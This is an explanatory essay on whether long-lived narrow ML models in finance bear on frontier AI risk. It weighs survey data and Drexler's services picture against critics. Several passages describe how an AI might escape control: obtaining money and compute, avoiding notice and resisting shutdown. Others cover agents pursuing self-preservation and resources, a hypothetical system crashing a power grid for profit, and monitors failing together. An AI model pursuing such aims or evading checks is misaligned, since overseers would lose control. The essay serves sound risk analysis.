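# Does the Persistence of Narrow Production Models Bear on Frontier AI Risk?

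## Narrow production models and frontier risk

Most machine learning in daily commercial use does one job, such as scoring card payments for fraud, forecasting retail demand, picking out defective parts in factories or ranking adverts on websites. Many of these narrow systems have stayed in service while general language models went from writing passable paragraphs to carrying out long software projects. Researchers who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control, are mostly concerned with the general systems. People have still treated the survival of narrow systems as evidence about that risk, and have drawn at least four different conclusions from it. Whether it supports any of them depends on what exactly has survived and on what each side would have expected to see anyway.

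### A fraud scorer and an agent

When someone pays by card, the bank has a fraction of a second to approve or decline the payment. Software collects facts about the payment, such as the amount, the kind of shop, the country and the minutes since the card's last use. A model turns these into one number, such as 0.03 or 0.91, that estimates the probability of fraud. The model does nothing else; separate code compares the number with thresholds the bank has chosen, and approves the payment, declines it or texts the cardholder.

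Fraud scoring is a standard use of what *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) calls classical machine learning. Engineers train a model on past records with known outcomes, adjusting its internal parameters until it reliably reproduces those outcomes. Gradient boosting, a popular design for this kind of data, adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

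Suppose the same bank gives its disputes team a general agent. An employee asks it to find out whether a customer's complaint about a £400 charge is justified, and to settle it. The Cambridge centre defines an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, selects and calls tools such as databases or other models, observes the intermediate results and revises its approach. This agent might read the account history, look up the merchant, draft a letter and, if the bank has connected it to the refund system, issue a refund. It might also call the fraud scorer. Nobody had to train it specifically on card disputes, and the next request could concern a tax memo or a broken web page.

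The scorer is a narrow model because engineers trained it for one task or a small family of tasks. It is also a production model because it is in regular operational use rather than in research or testing. A general-purpose model can also be in production. Such a model can do many unrelated tasks without retraining for each, and it is usually called a foundation model when other people build on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so a model can lose the label without changing. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions, for example through software tools. Frontier risk is the risk of catastrophe from frontier models and the agents built on them.

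### Generality, capability, autonomy and permission

Ranking all AI systems on one scale of danger, from the fraud scorer to the frontier agent, conflates four properties that vary separately. Generality is the range of tasks a system can attempt. Capability is how well it does them and how hard a task it can manage. Autonomy is how far it proceeds without a person directing the steps. Permission is what the surrounding software and the organisation allow it to access or change.

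A chess engine beats every human player but can only play chess, so it is highly capable in its domain and has almost no generality. A small language model on a phone is general but not very capable, since it will attempt nearly any task but does many of them badly. A frontier model in a plain chat window is both general and capable, but it only answers a message and then waits for the next one. A fraud-scoring model has much narrower abilities than the chat model, but it has more permission to act on the world once a bank connects its output to the payment system, because it can then block a customer's payment.

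British banks and insurers offer a measured example of the gap between what AI agents can do and what firms permit them to do. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives figures from a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's main financial regulators. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents. The same share used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement as they run. Even counting plans for the following year, no more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

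Initiating a payment is not hard for software. The 9% figure is low mostly because of what firms are willing to allow, which a firm can change with a policy decision and some new access rights. A low figure for autonomy in banking is therefore much better evidence of banks' caution in 2026 than of the limits of the systems they bought.

### What the surveys count

A very large number of separate narrow models are in use, each with a small role. Nobody has a census of this long tail, but finance has some of the better counts because regulators ask for them.

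The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), produced jointly with the FCA, provides a baseline from a survey of 118 firms. Foundation models made up 17% of AI use cases. Gradient boosting made up 32%, and models based on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, made up 10%. The rest were spread across random forests, decision trees, linear models, clustering methods and older kinds of neural network. (The 17% and the 10% are hard to reconcile, since nearly all foundation models are transformers, but the survey counted third-party and proprietary models as a separate type, which may explain the difference.) The median firm had nine use cases, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. Firms rated 62% of use cases as low in materiality, meaning impact on the business, which roughly fits the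 description of a "long tail".

In the 2024 survey, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. The Bank of England described 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning they could make a range of decisions alone but brought in a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. Foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases, so even if all of them made automated decisions, at least 38% of all use cases combined automated decisions with some other kind of model. Firms were therefore automating decisions with non-foundation models, most of them presumably narrow, well before AI agents became a concern.

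The Cambridge centre's later, broader survey covered 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were financial-technology companies and 149 were traditional institutions. Counting pilots as use, 75% of the firms used classical machine learning, 71% used generative AI and 52% used agents. For agents, 29% of firms were piloting them and 23% had gone further. Among traditional institutions, slightly more used generative AI (75%) than classical machine learning (73%).

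These are percentages of firms, whereas the 2024 British figures were percentages of uses. A bank with three hundred scoring models and one chatbot trial counts once in each category, so the Cambridge figures don't measure how large the long tail is or whether it is shrinking. But if 75% of firms use one kind of system and 71% use the other, at least 46% must use both, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which general models replace narrow ones as soon as firms adopt them.

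The ranking also depends on how techniques are grouped. Classical machine learning leads in the Cambridge data as a broad family, but when the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance compared individual techniques, respondents reported wider use of generative AI and agents than of supervised learning or time-series methods. The researchers also warn that participation was voluntary, firms assessed themselves, and the sample leans towards smaller institutions and perhaps towards those already keen on AI.

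By October 2026 the British baseline was out of date. Generative AI accounted for 56% of all AI systems that firms reported in the new survey, according to DIGIT. The regulators cautioned against comparing this directly with the earlier 17%. The category had changed from foundation models to generative AI, the unit from use cases to systems, and the number of respondents from 118 to 196. Firms also took part voluntarily, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted while the survey was open. Still, relabelling alone seems unlikely to explain an increase of that size.

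By a rough calculation, older kinds of model lost their majority at UK financial firms between 2024 and 2026 but grew in number. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports survey results in which high-materiality systems fell from 16% of the total in 2024 to about 7% in 2026 but increased in number. The total must therefore have grown to at least 2.3 times its 2024 size. The 44% of systems that were not generative in 2026 would then slightly outnumber all the use cases of 2024, of which 83% were non-foundation models. More firms answered in 2026, though, so the typical firm may well run fewer of the older models than before.

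These counts omit much that a safety argument would need. One foundation model can support hundreds of use cases, and 76% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey used models from OpenAI. Counting uses therefore makes general-purpose AI look more dispersed than it is, while counting distinct models would make it look tiny. Neither count measures how many decisions a system makes per day. The British systems are also unevenly distributed. Wraight reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of them, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems. Firms also can't report models they don't know about. Only 24% said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they get from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, so some vendor products that a bank counts as one system may contain several models, narrow or general-purpose.

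For frontier risk, the most important omission from both surveys is internal deployment, the use of a model by its own developer. This can begin before the public has any access. Because the surveys look only at AI in finance, even a complete inventory of the models in British banks would not measure internal deployment.

### Four conclusions from one fact

People who think the persistence of narrow models is significant draw different conclusions from it, and the arguments get muddled when someone treats support for one conclusion as support for another.

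If bounded, task-specific systems keep their place for decades, one possible conclusion is that the most advanced AI may also consist of many such systems and need never become a single agent with goals of its own. Eric Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services is the best-known version of this idea. It assumes that what firms use for routine work today is a guide to how people will organise much more capable AI later.

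A different inference is that because narrow models make or save money, companies might have less reason to pay for general agents, and the race to build them might slow. That could be true even if general agents are feasible and would be dangerous once built. It could also be wrong even if the services picture is right, because most companies that earn money from fraud scoring don't train frontier models.

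On the slow-diffusion view, organisations take up new technology over decades, and the effects of AI, including its dangers, arrive at that pace. Old models still in service are evidence for this view only if organisations keep them because they are slow to adopt new ones. A bank may instead keep its fraud scorer because it is cheap, quick and accurate. A count of models in service cannot distinguish between these reasons.

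The remaining conclusion is about where danger lies, and people disagree about it. Some note that thousands of narrow models have run for years without catastrophe and infer that worry about AI in general is overdone. Others hold the concentration view, that nearly all catastrophic risk comes from the few most capable general systems. They can accept the same record and reply that it doesn't cover those systems. A third group sees a hazard in the sheer number of connected narrow systems. All three groups accept the same count of models but disagree about which properties make a system dangerous, so counting more models will not settle the disagreement.

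### When a fact bears on a claim

There is a standard test for whether an observation supports one hypothesis over another. Ask how probable the observation would be if the first hypothesis were true, ask the same for the second, and divide. The result is the likelihood ratio. It multiplies the odds that someone gave the first hypothesis beforehand:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{first hypothesis})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{second hypothesis})}$$

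A likelihood ratio near one barely changes the odds, however well established the observation is. People often make the mistake of carefully establishing that a fact is true and then assuming that it supports their side.

Consider two hypotheses about the form advanced AI will take: that it will consist of many bounded services, or that it will centre on general agents. Suppose a large long tail of narrow models is 90% likely under the first and 85% likely under the second, since general agents could themselves build and run narrow models. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so someone who began at even odds would move from 50% to about 51% on the first hypothesis. These percentages are illustrative, and the result depends on how much they differ. If a long tail were only 30% likely under the second hypothesis, the ratio would be 3 and the same person would move from 50% to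 75%. Anyone who argues that persistence is strong evidence for the first hypothesis therefore has to explain why a world of general agents would probably have lost its narrow models.

The test also gives a reason to watch for the disappearance of narrow models, which would be more informative than their survival because both hypotheses make their survival likely. With the same illustrative numbers, the absence of a large long tail would be 10% likely under the services hypothesis and 15% likely under the other, so seeing it would lower a person's credence in the services hypothesis from 50% to 40%.

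Adding more examples doesn't help much either, because they are not independent. Fraud scorers, demand forecasts and defect detectors stay in service for much the same reasons, chiefly that they are cheap and fast and that their owners have already tested them. Those reasons apply under either hypothesis, so after the first few cases the rest add almost nothing. If each surviving narrow model were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.06, about forty of them would move a person from 50% to 90%, and any large bank could supply forty. A more specific observation could be stronger evidence. Suppose firms kept choosing separate narrow systems for work where a general agent was just as cheap and reliable, and where they had already given the agent permission to act. That would be a good deal less likely in a world heading towards general agents than the mere existence of a long tail is.

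## The argument that durable narrow models support a services picture of AI

The services picture comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who developed it between 2016 and 2018. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI could develop as a growing collection of services, each performing some task for a client. Together, these services could become as capable as the single machine that many people worried about an AI catastrophe imagined at the time, which would have its own goals and keep rewriting itself to become more intelligent. Drexler called the end state comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. No single service has to do everything, but together they can do nearly anything, because one of the services is the development of new ones.

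The survival of narrow models for decades may look like a sign that Drexler was right. He based his argument on how engineers were building AI in the 2010s, and the continued use of fraud scorers and ad rankers looks like more evidence of the same kind. How much it adds depends on which of his claims it is meant to support.

### What Drexler means by a service

Drexler defines a service as any task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another piece of software. In a self-driving car, the part that recognises pedestrians serves the part that plans the car's movements. He describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. That ability doesn't have to be inside one machine, just as an economy can make almost any product although no single firm can.

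He also distinguishes learning from performance. "Intelligent" can describe a child who learns quickly or an expert who already performs well. Humans combine the two abilities, though an expert who could no longer form new memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate them by training a model, fixing its parameters and releasing a version that doesn't change until they replace it. One safety benefit is that testers can examine the same model customers will use.

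The separation also lets developers pool experience. If N self-driving cars send their data to one training centre, they collect a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single car would need, and the training cost per car falls by the same factor.

### Faster research without a self-improving agent

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler accepts that this could happen but rejects the assumption that a self-modifying agent has to drive it. He argues that if advances in AI can gradually automate every human task, they can gradually automate all of AI research, because the parts that people still do are human tasks.

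AI research divides into jobs such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network designs and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that is good at everything. By 2017 researchers were already using machine learning to find better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define what the software searched through. Better tools speed up research, which produces better tools. This process might produce an agent that modifies itself, but it can run without one.

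Even if long-lived narrow models support the services picture, they don't imply slow progress or a gentle transition. Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace of progress, and he warned that ordinary harms such as misuse and economic disruption could arrive sooner than people expected.

### Bounded tasks and broad knowledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. Drexler replies that this applies to goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A translation system's task ends with the sentence, so acquiring computers for later use would only waste resources. Developers who optimise such a system for quality and cost also remove any computation that doesn't help translate the sentence. Strong optimisation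 therefore constrains a system with a bounded task, although it is alarming in an agent with open-ended goals.

However, the bound comes from the task people set, not from the training method. Drexler gives the example of a system with full internet access whose objective is to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet against some shares and then crash a power grid to lower their price.

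A system with a bounded task can still have broad knowledge. Some understanding of chemistry helps in translating a chemistry paper, and Drexler imagined translators that had superhuman knowledge of the world but still only translated. The word "narrow" can therefore mislead, because a fraud scorer is narrow in both its task and its knowledge, while Drexler's translator is narrow only in its task. The scorer has hardly any ability that it could use for other purposes, so its good record is weak evidence that the translator would keep to its task.

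### Broad ability from narrower parts

If each service is bounded, comprehensive ability has to come from combining services. Drexler takes division of labour as his model. A chemical company needs people who know organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. They can learn in parallel because their fields depend little on one another, and coordinating them is a separate job that takes only some knowledge of each field. He expected similar advantages in machine learning. A driving system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, whereas a separate model of human behaviour could learn this from playgrounds and serve many other systems.

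One of his technical examples was a 2017 translation network with thousands of small subnetworks called experts. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialise in particular features of meaning and grammar without being assigned them, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. Specialisation did emerge here because it was efficient. But one developer trained all the experts together inside one model, so someone who expects large unified systems could cite the example just as well.

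Something also has to match each task to the right service. Drexler proposed representing both as vectors, long lists of numbers that a network learns in such a way that similar things get similar lists. For a task vector *t* and a service vector *s*, a common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(t,s)=\frac{t\cdot s}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

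A value near 1 means a close match, and unrelated vectors with many dimensions usually score near 0. The system sends the task to the service with the highest score. If no service scores well, it sends the task to a slower service that uses more resources to train or design something new.

Drexler could cite a large-scale search of this kind, which the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products among billions of items and customers. Recommending a product is much easier, though, because one good item is enough. A hard task may need several services whose outputs fit together, used in an order that changes as the work goes on. Drexler was more confident in this "task space" as a way to think about AI than as a design.

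### Description and recommendation

Drexler claims that developers build AI as task-focused services and can continue to do so up to superhuman levels of ability. He also argues that they should, because competing services, independent critics and tests of separate parts give people more ways to catch mistakes than a single opaque agent does. He thought it fortunate that developers were already on the safer path, since they would be more willing to stay on it.

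Evidence that developers build AI as services doesn't automatically support the recommendation that they should. A survey of the models that banks run can bear on how developers build AI, but it can't show that services are safer, which would take a comparison with agents of similar ability. The recommendation could be sound even if developers ignored it, and the case for bounded services would be more urgent if they were racing to build unified agents.

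Drexler argued that self-modifying general agents offer no compelling practical value over services. He still thought people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it, and that powerful AI services would make building them easier.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has followed Drexler's work for more than a decade, thinks neither label quite fits. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) describes the work as a map of what people could build, which should help them choose well. On that reading, the survival of narrow models hardly matters, since an option can exist whether or not anyone takes it. An argument from persistence also needs to answer questions that Cotton-Barratt says Drexler mostly leaves aside, including when people would want agents even with powerful services available, and what to make of the trend towards very large models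 that only a few companies can afford.

### The record of software and the analogy with minds

To forecast what advanced AI will look like, people have to decide which past cases to learn from. The human mind is an obvious candidate because it is the only general intelligence anyone has seen, and it comes in individuals who learn, act and pursue long-term goals. But human minds evolved under selection for self-preservation, whereas developers select AI systems for how well they perform tasks.

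The history of software offers far more cases, and software engineers at least do the same kind of work as AI developers. For decades they have built complex programs from separate parts with defined interfaces. The AI products of the 2010s, such as translators, speech recognisers and image classifiers, were also specialised services. On this view, anyone who expects advanced AI to break the pattern has to explain why it would.

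In 2019 that record couldn't show that specialised AI was better, because developers didn't know how to make any other kind. The persistence of narrow models partly addresses this problem. Companies can now buy general-purpose models, yet many of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey still use classical machine learning alongside them. If specialised systems remain in use despite a real alternative because they are cheaper, faster and easier to test, their success is not just a by-product of immature technology. Their use might even grow, since better AI also makes specialised systems cheaper to develop.

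That inference seems reasonable for tasks like fraud scoring. Extending it to everything people might want from advanced AI requires explaining which tasks stay separate and why.

### How large a bundle of tasks is efficient

The economist Robin Hanson supplied part of such an account in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), which asks how "lumpy" AI services are, meaning how large a bundle of tasks it is efficient to put in one system. A lump becomes frightening when its scope is wide enough for the wrong values to do great damage and when splitting it up would be very inefficient. Hanson had earlier argued, similarly, that innovation rarely comes in lumps large enough for one small project to overtake the world.

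Hanson compares this with the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to concentrate each industry in a few giant firms, but according to Hanson, most scholars now doubt that firms would grow that large even without regulation. Economists explain firm size partly by whether firms make things themselves or buy them. A firm tends to make things that must be closely coordinated with its core decisions or that are hard to specify in a contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. The comparison fits Drexler's picture, which Hanson traces to a 1988 proposal by Drexler and Mark Miller for computing systems whose modules have separate resources and property rights.

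Critics such as Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, expected efficiency to favour large unified systems. Hanson thought they dismissed past experience too quickly. He argued that people have often overestimated how easy it is to create huge firms, and that novices make the same mistake about large software systems with little internal structure.

Hanson's comparison explains well why an ad ranker can last. The ranker takes in facts about a user and an advert and returns a score, so its interface is about as simple as a contract for a standard part. But the same reasoning implies larger systems where people can't specify the parts of a job in advance, as in a research project whose next step depends on the result of the last one.

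Peter McCluskey, another commentator whom Hanson quotes, used curing cancer as an example. Drexler would want people to break that goal into narrower ones and check each one, which McCluskey guessed might delay a cure by hours to months. He didn't think the delay would clearly create a strong incentive to use a general agent, but the example came close enough to unsettle him. Most narrow models with long service records do jobs with simple interfaces, so their survival is weak evidence about jobs like curing cancer.

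Hanson also observes that particular kinds of system have often become more or less integrated, and that these changes are weak evidence about the global trend. He meant this as a warning against concluding too much from machine-learning systems with little visible structure, but it applies equally to concluding too much from fraud scorers.

Unlike a company, which can't copy its best chemist, an AI developer can copy a trained model at little cost and can train a single model on chemistry, finance and law together. If learning each subject makes the model better at the others, it may be efficient to combine many more subjects in one model than the history of firms would suggest.

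### One technology that supplies many services

In 2019 Drexler doubted that training one system on everything would work well. He noted that researchers had trouble transferring learning even between similar video games, and thought it implausible that a single undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. A month after his report appeared, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model.

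In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but that a single general technology was now providing translation, summaries, medical answers, code and more. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a unified general system would be more complex to build than a set of services. He also said that general agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and he considered their development likely.

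He still thought his abstract model fitted the facts. Companies adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so generality can make specialisation easier, and most applications at the time were bounded services. This is a fair defence of the 2019 text, which defined services by what they do and left the implementation open. But it weakens the argument from persistence. If a general model answering tax questions counts as a service, the services picture could be true in a world without any separately trained narrow models, so their survival does little to test it.

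Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposed a revision in the same year. He had taken from Drexler's report a picture in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, starting with the cheapest, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. Such an approach becomes very wasteful once good performance requires enormous training runs. Barnett imagined that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but that developers could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. In billions of dollars, the costs of automating *n* tasks are:

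$$C_{\text{separate}}(n)=1000n \qquad\qquad C_{\text{shared}}(n)=999+n$$

The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for 100 tasks, training a separate model for each costs $100 trillion, while the shared approach costs about $1.1 trillion. Once someone had paid for the general model, automation could go quickly from almost nothing to almost everything. Hanson thought such a large innovation lump was unlikely.

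How much sharing saves depends on the split between common and task-specific costs, which Barnett invented. If only half the cost were common, sharing would save at most half. The claim that sharing lowers costs is harder to dispute, and it follows from reasoning Drexler himself used. Just as pooling data from a thousand cars spreads the cost of learning to drive, a foundation model spreads the cost of learning across unrelated tasks.

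Barnett still expected specialisation, because general models cost more to run. A company that only wants translation has reason to shrink its model as far as it can without losing quality. But these specialised models would descend from a few general ones and might inherit their flaws, and only a few firms could afford to train the originals. The models in service could look as varied as they do today even though nearly all of them came from the same few firms.

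### Whether millions of copies are many AIs

Barnett credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, disagreed, and he and Barnett argued about how to count AIs.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, were identical. They had the same memories, received the same upgrades and had roughly the same values, apart from whatever a user's instructions changed. People who feared a single powerful agent had always expected it to copy itself, so the existence of many copies did not count against their view. He thought there were only a handful of AIs in the relevant sense, made by three big labs.

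Barnett replied that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models but not obviously more unified. He said its copies didn't plot together towards long-term goals, and each performed a bounded service, much as Drexler had described. If some later model took over the world, Barnett expected it to do so through a coalition of millions of copies. Kokotajlo doubted that anything would divide such copies in the first place. He added that companies were selling services rather than agents mainly because of business strategy, and that this was changing.

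Kokotajlo had the stronger argument about ancestry. Barnett's point about behaviour was accurate in 2023 but has weakened as companies have deployed agents, although an agent that can only handle a bank's complaints still does a bounded job.

Safety depends less on how many AIs there are than on whether they fail independently. Drexler relied on some services to criticise and test others, and he noted that such checks depend on independence. If each checker misses a dangerous plan 10% of the time, three that err independently will all miss it once in a thousand cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), while three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it once in ten. Copies with different instructions and information would probably fall in between. Thousands of services built on one model may therefore give much less protection than the same number of independent services, and most firms in the Cambridge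 survey used models from the same developer.

Kokotajlo described a world somewhat similar to Drexler's forecast, with millions of differently adapted versions of the largest models, belonging to different companies. In 2023 he saw something like this only among smaller models. Whether such a world comes about depends on what companies do with models derived from frontier models, and how old their fraud-scoring models are has little bearing on that.

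### Compound systems

Drexler's more recent writing puts less weight on separate specialised models and more on how people combine AI systems. Drexler (2026) says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that compound systems have become "dominant" and that orchestration has become central. In orchestration, one system divides a task, calls other models or tools to do the parts, and combines the results.

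He compares this to how institutions carry out projects as large as a Moon landing. Planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose between them, separate units carry out bounded jobs, and monitors report problems so the planners can revise the plan. AI systems could do much of this work while people make the main choices, and no part of the arrangement would need an open-ended goal. Drexler claims that high capability doesn't require autonomous agents with long-term goals, though he doesn't say such agents are impossible.

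Drexler's evidence that compound systems are "dominant" is thin. A footnote quotes a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research, according to which such systems "increasingly" obtained the best results. That is a weaker claim, and it was about two years old when he cited it. The trend is plausible, since agents routinely call databases and other software. But a compound system need not contain narrow models. Its planner, critic and programmer may all be the same general model with three sets of instructions. The spread of compound systems could therefore vindicate Drexler's ideas about organisation without showing that separately trained narrow models will continue to play a role.

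### From lasting services to comprehensive ability

An ad ranker that stays in service for ten years shows that a narrow service can endure, but not that narrow services can combine into the comprehensive ability needed to replace a general agent. Drexler recognised in 2019 that broad ability would need some mechanism for composing narrow systems, and another ten years of ranking adverts would not test such a mechanism.

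Businesses already combine narrow models with other software, as when a bank connects its fraud scorer to the payment system. But engineers fixed those connections in advance, for a task they understood. Drexler distinguishes such hard-wiring from matching tasks to services while the work is under way. A comprehensive system would have to do a lot of this matching, including for tasks nobody had planned for.

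A system built from reliable services can still be unreliable. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and a different service performs each one correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds only about 36% of the time. Checks and retries can improve these figures, but success then depends on how well something detects errors and reorganises the work, which a fraud scorer's service record doesn't measure.

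General language models are an obvious candidate for this coordinating role, and some agents already call narrow models as tools. Drexler himself expected in 2023 that the most versatile services would interpret what people want and coordinate other models. He thought these services would function much like general agents that share their users' aims, but with architectures that made them easier to direct and monitor. The coordinator in such a system provides most of the breadth, so the narrow models it calls could stay in use indefinitely without making the system less general.

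## The argument that catastrophic risk lies in a few general systems

Someone who holds the concentration view would look for danger in the system that coordinates Drexler's AI services, because that system has to be fairly general. On this view, the number of fraud-scoring models a bank runs is no reason for either reassurance or alarm.

### What a catastrophe would take

To escape human control permanently, an AI system would have to obtain computers or money, avoid notice, and adapt if people noticed and tried to stop it. It would need broad competence and the ability to plan over long periods and act in many domains. According to this argument, only a few systems come close to having all of these, so the risk depends on the most capable systems rather than the average one.

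*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the same idea through a list of ways to make an agent safer. Developers can restrict its knowledge to one field, limit the actions it can take, or keep it from planning beyond a short horizon. A typical fraud scorer has all three restrictions.

Suppose that a system poses no catastrophic risk until its combined abilities *a* pass some threshold *a*\*, and that each system *i* above the threshold has a small yearly probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The total yearly risk is then roughly:

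$$R \approx \sum_{i:\,a_i > a^*} p_i$$

This sum counts only systems above the threshold, so it excludes fraud scorers. If one of ten AI systems is above the threshold, adding 99,990 narrow models divides the average risk per system by 10,000 but doesn't change the total. The remark that almost all AI in use is harmless is about the average, and it could be true even if the world were in great danger.

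The claim that an AI needs all of these abilities to cause a catastrophe is weaker when people supply some of them. A model that designs proteins can't plan an attack, but a person planning one could use it, which makes some specialised models dangerous. Narrow systems that interact might also fail together without any of them planning it. The argument is strongest for loss of control to an AI, and weaker for misuse and accidents.

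### Expected losses in an invented case

A calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided the comparison can be. Imagine 100,000 narrow models, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $10 million loss, and one general system with a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected yearly losses are:

$$\text{narrow models: } 100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$10\text{ million} = \$100\text{ million}$$

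$$\text{general system: } 0.01 \times \$10\text{ trillion} = \$100\text{ billion}$$

The general system accounts for a thousand times as much risk as all the narrow models together, and it would take 100 million narrow models to match it. Reducing the general system's risk from 1% to 0.999% would lower total risk as much as preventing every narrow failure.

The result depends on a cap on the loss that each narrow model can cause. If just one of the 100,000 could cause a $10 trillion loss, at the same odds of 1 in 10,000, it would add $1 billion to the expected total, ten times as much as all the others combined. The permissions that a bank gives a fraud scorer are mainly what limit the damage it can do, so the bank could raise the cap by granting more permissions, without changing the model.

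The numbers also assume that models fail independently. In that case, about ten fail in an average year, and the chance that thirty or more fail, causing a loss of at least $300 million, is about 1 in 4 million. If they all failed together or not at all, the expected loss would still be $100 million a year, but it would come from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion at once. Correlated failure can therefore make the long tail a source of catastrophe without changing the average loss.

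Nobody has measured the 1% figure. The comparison reverses only if the true figure is below 1 in 100,000, which leaves a lot of room for error, but no record of past catastrophes can rule out a figure that low for today's systems. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave superintelligent AI more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Those are opinions about a future technology, so they don't give a yearly rate for current models. Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood is very hard to determine, and they argue for caution because the harm would be so severe.

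### Whether services can be both safe and competitive

The services picture offers a way around the argument, since it promises broad competence without any system that is dangerous on its own.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Drexler that a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

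He thought weak services would be hard to combine because many jobs don't divide into separate tasks. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that understanding between several services, or how a service that understood the ideas would work with another that wrote the essay. He didn't object to modules themselves, but he expected a system in which people had to specify, or even just understand, every module to lose to one that had learned its own structure.

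When the services are strong, the risk comes from the overseer that decides which ones to use. It needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to run for as long as the plan it supervises. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process once those people no longer contributed, and perhaps to give the remaining system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

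Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their real disagreement was about how well such an overseer could compete. That seems right. Ngo also conceded that he expected AI services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system, and that he thought a superintelligent system of services would be much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

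This concession helps the concentration view because it puts most of the risk in the agents. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, more than the four and a half removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths. Ngo therefore thought technical researchers should mainly work on agents unless the risk from services was much easier to reduce, though he was less confident of this than of his other claims.

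### Whether unified systems win

Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, had a more empirical reason to expect unified systems to outperform structured ones. In deep learning, developers had repeatedly got better results by training a whole system on the final result, known as end-to-end training, than by designing its parts. This had happened in computer vision and language, and seemed to be under way in robotics. Shah expected structured services to come first, because they tend to need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power, data and model capacity grew.

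Drexler replied by email that this intuition was wrong and came from an illusion of simplicity. People who put the machinery in an opaque box stop seeing it, but the box still has to contain it. This is a fair warning to anyone who assumes "one agent" is simple to build. It is less informative about what training can produce, and Drexler conceded in 2023 that language models had undercut this part of his case.

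But an integrated system isn't necessarily dangerous. Shah separated the question of whether systems would be modular or opaque from the question of whether opaque ones would have long-term goals. He wasn't sure how much he and Drexler disagreed about goals. He thought it reasonable to predict that integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and never search broadly for long-term plans. He still worried that training might produce "inner optimizers", systems with their own search processes aimed at something other than what their developers wanted.

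### The component that holds the general intelligence

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, made a harsher version of Ngo's argument in 2022. He expected that if people split an AI system into services, either the services would leave out what matters about intelligence and make no difference, or one of them would end up with enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem. That is the problem of getting a highly capable system to reliably pursue what people want. He presented this as a conversation with an imaginary Drexler and warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals he discussed.

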